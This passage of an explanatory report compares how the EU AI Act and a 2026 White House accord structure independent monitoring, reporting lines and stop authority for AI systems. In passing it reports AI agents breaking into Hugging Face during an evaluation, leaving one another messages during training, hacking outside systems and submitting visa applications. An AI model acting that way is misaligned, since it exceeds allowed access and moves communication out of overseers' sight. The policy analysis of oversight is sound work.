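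An agent's risk category can also change. If the shop asks its refund agent to score the customer service staff on how well they handle complaints, the agent becomes high-risk and the shop takes on a provider's duties, so somebody has to notice the change. The Act also lets a provider decide that a system on the Annex III list poses too little risk to count as high-risk, as long as it documents the reasons and the system doesn't profile people. Banks face a similar difficulty with self-assessment when the business rates the risk of its own agents.

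The list does not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face either, because they were taking a hacking test. Under separate rules in the Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those rules don't require a separate monitoring team.

### The dates after the 2026 deferral

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin taking effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products such as toys. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the first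 group and 12 for the second, and adds that the EU withdrew none of the rules already in force.

A hiring agent is a stand-alone system, so Article 26 doesn't require the shop to monitor one until December 2027. European discrimination and data protection laws already apply to the shop's hiring, but they don't specify whom it should assign to monitor the agent.

The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless somebody later changes their design significantly. A shop that installs a hiring agent in early 2027 and doesn't change it could remain exempt for years. But few agents stay the same for that long, and regulators may well treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

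### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that name. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the document is two pages long, and signatures take up one of them.

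webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
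2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This is much closer to the banks' three lines than anything in Article 26. The people who run the monitoring are in the first layer, those who check it are in the second, and the fourth layer lists them separately. But the signatories describe only the external auditor and the board committee as independent. They don't say the internal team must be independent of the builders, so a company could staff it with engineers from the group whose models it checks.

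The accord is clearest about reporting. If the internal team finds that a monitor has stopped working, the board committee should hear of it, even if the head of research would prefer otherwise. But a team that reports to a board committee can still be managed day to day by the head of research, who sets its budget and its members' pay. At Klarna, the board appoints the heads of the control functions and sets their pay, which protects them better than a right to report.

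The reported text does not mention access to evidence. It may imply a right to read traces, since the team can hardly judge whether monitoring works without reading them, but a company that gave its team only weekly summaries could still claim to have kept its promise.

The text is vague about whether the team can stop a model. Companies must "empower" the team to ensure that problems are fixed. One company could read this as letting the team suspend a model, while another might only let it open a ticket and ask about progress. JPMorgan's model reviewers were also promised that the faults they had found would be fixed, but nobody fixed them.

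It's also unclear whether the accord's "training and deployment" includes evaluations. OpenAI's agents first left one another messages during training, which the accord covers, but they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The dates in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The statement lists SpaceX instead of its AI business, xAI.

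| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, manager and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit has to be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | When the controls have to be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the standards have to contain |
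| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it will happen, since the companies only "aim" to hold it |

The September text gave the internal team the job of checking whether the company's monitoring worked. In December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that the team itself, like the external auditor, would "monitor model safety". If the team does the monitoring itself, someone outside the team has to check that work. The change may just be loose drafting in a short press statement.

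Some companies could probably meet the December wording without changing anything. OpenAI, for example, already has a Safety Oversight team and agreements with outside assessors. The deadlines may matter more for companies that have published less about their monitoring, such as Meta and xAI.

Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Nobody assigns the auditors at random or repeats a sample of their work. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even though an AI company has more reputation to lose than a textile plant.

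Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the White House has not defined the "critical areas" around which the companies promised controls. Faisal also notes that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. This may help them agree on common standards, but the task force will receive their news through a group they belong to.

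### What companies and critics say

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation after an alarming run of safety failures. It reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of the strongest models, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026).

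Basu also writes that, on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who gave warnings but could not make anyone act on them. Reporting to a board committee might have helped them, depending on how often it met and whether it wanted to hear from staff.

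The deadlines made the accord somewhat more serious. Semafor, which first reported them, wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement but still called it nonbinding (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have visibly broken a promise, whereas nobody could have said when a company broke the September promise.

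The task force's leaders have also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They sent the warning in October, when the task force took up its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

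A reporting system without a duty to monitor can put careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that reads all its agents' traces will find more incidents to report than one that reads a tenth of them, and may look worse to officials and journalists. The government could reduce this problem by asking each company to report the share of traces it reads along with its incidents.

### A legal duty or a separate team

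The AI Act and the accord cover different parts of a monitoring team's independence.

| Part | AI Act, for high-risk systems | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The company decides | Reports go to a board committee, but the team's manager is unspecified |
| Incentives | No rule on overseers' pay | No rule on the team's pay |
| Access to evidence | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for six months | Unspecified |
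| Technical independence | No rule that monitors must use a different model | No such rule |
| Authority to stop | Overseers need authority and a way to halt the system, and the company must suspend a dangerous one | The company must "empower" the team to get problems fixed |
| Penalty | For a large deployer, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The duty to suspend a dangerous system is the strongest rule in either document, but it applies only once the deployer has reason to think there is a risk, and someone has to make that judgment. If the shop's overseer also built the hiring agent, she might see that no one over 50 reached the top 20, sincerely conclude that the older applicants probably had weaker computer skills, and keep the agent running. An inspector who saw the figures a year later could conclude that the shop had broken the law, but by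 then the agent would have rejected another year's applicants.

An AI company's internal team under the accord would have less reason to explain such a pattern away, at least if it was separate from the builders. It could report the problem to the board committee in January, but if the committee preferred to wait until after a product launch in March, neither the team nor the government could do anything more under the accord.

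The Act permits a company to give its Article 26 duties to a separate team, which can avoid the first problem. The shop could have somebody outside the recruitment department oversee the hiring agent, and let her suspend it without asking the recruitment manager. Whether regulators will expect this depends partly on how they interpret "authority". They could accept an overseer who can only overrule individual rankings, or insist on one who can switch the agent off even if her own manager objects.
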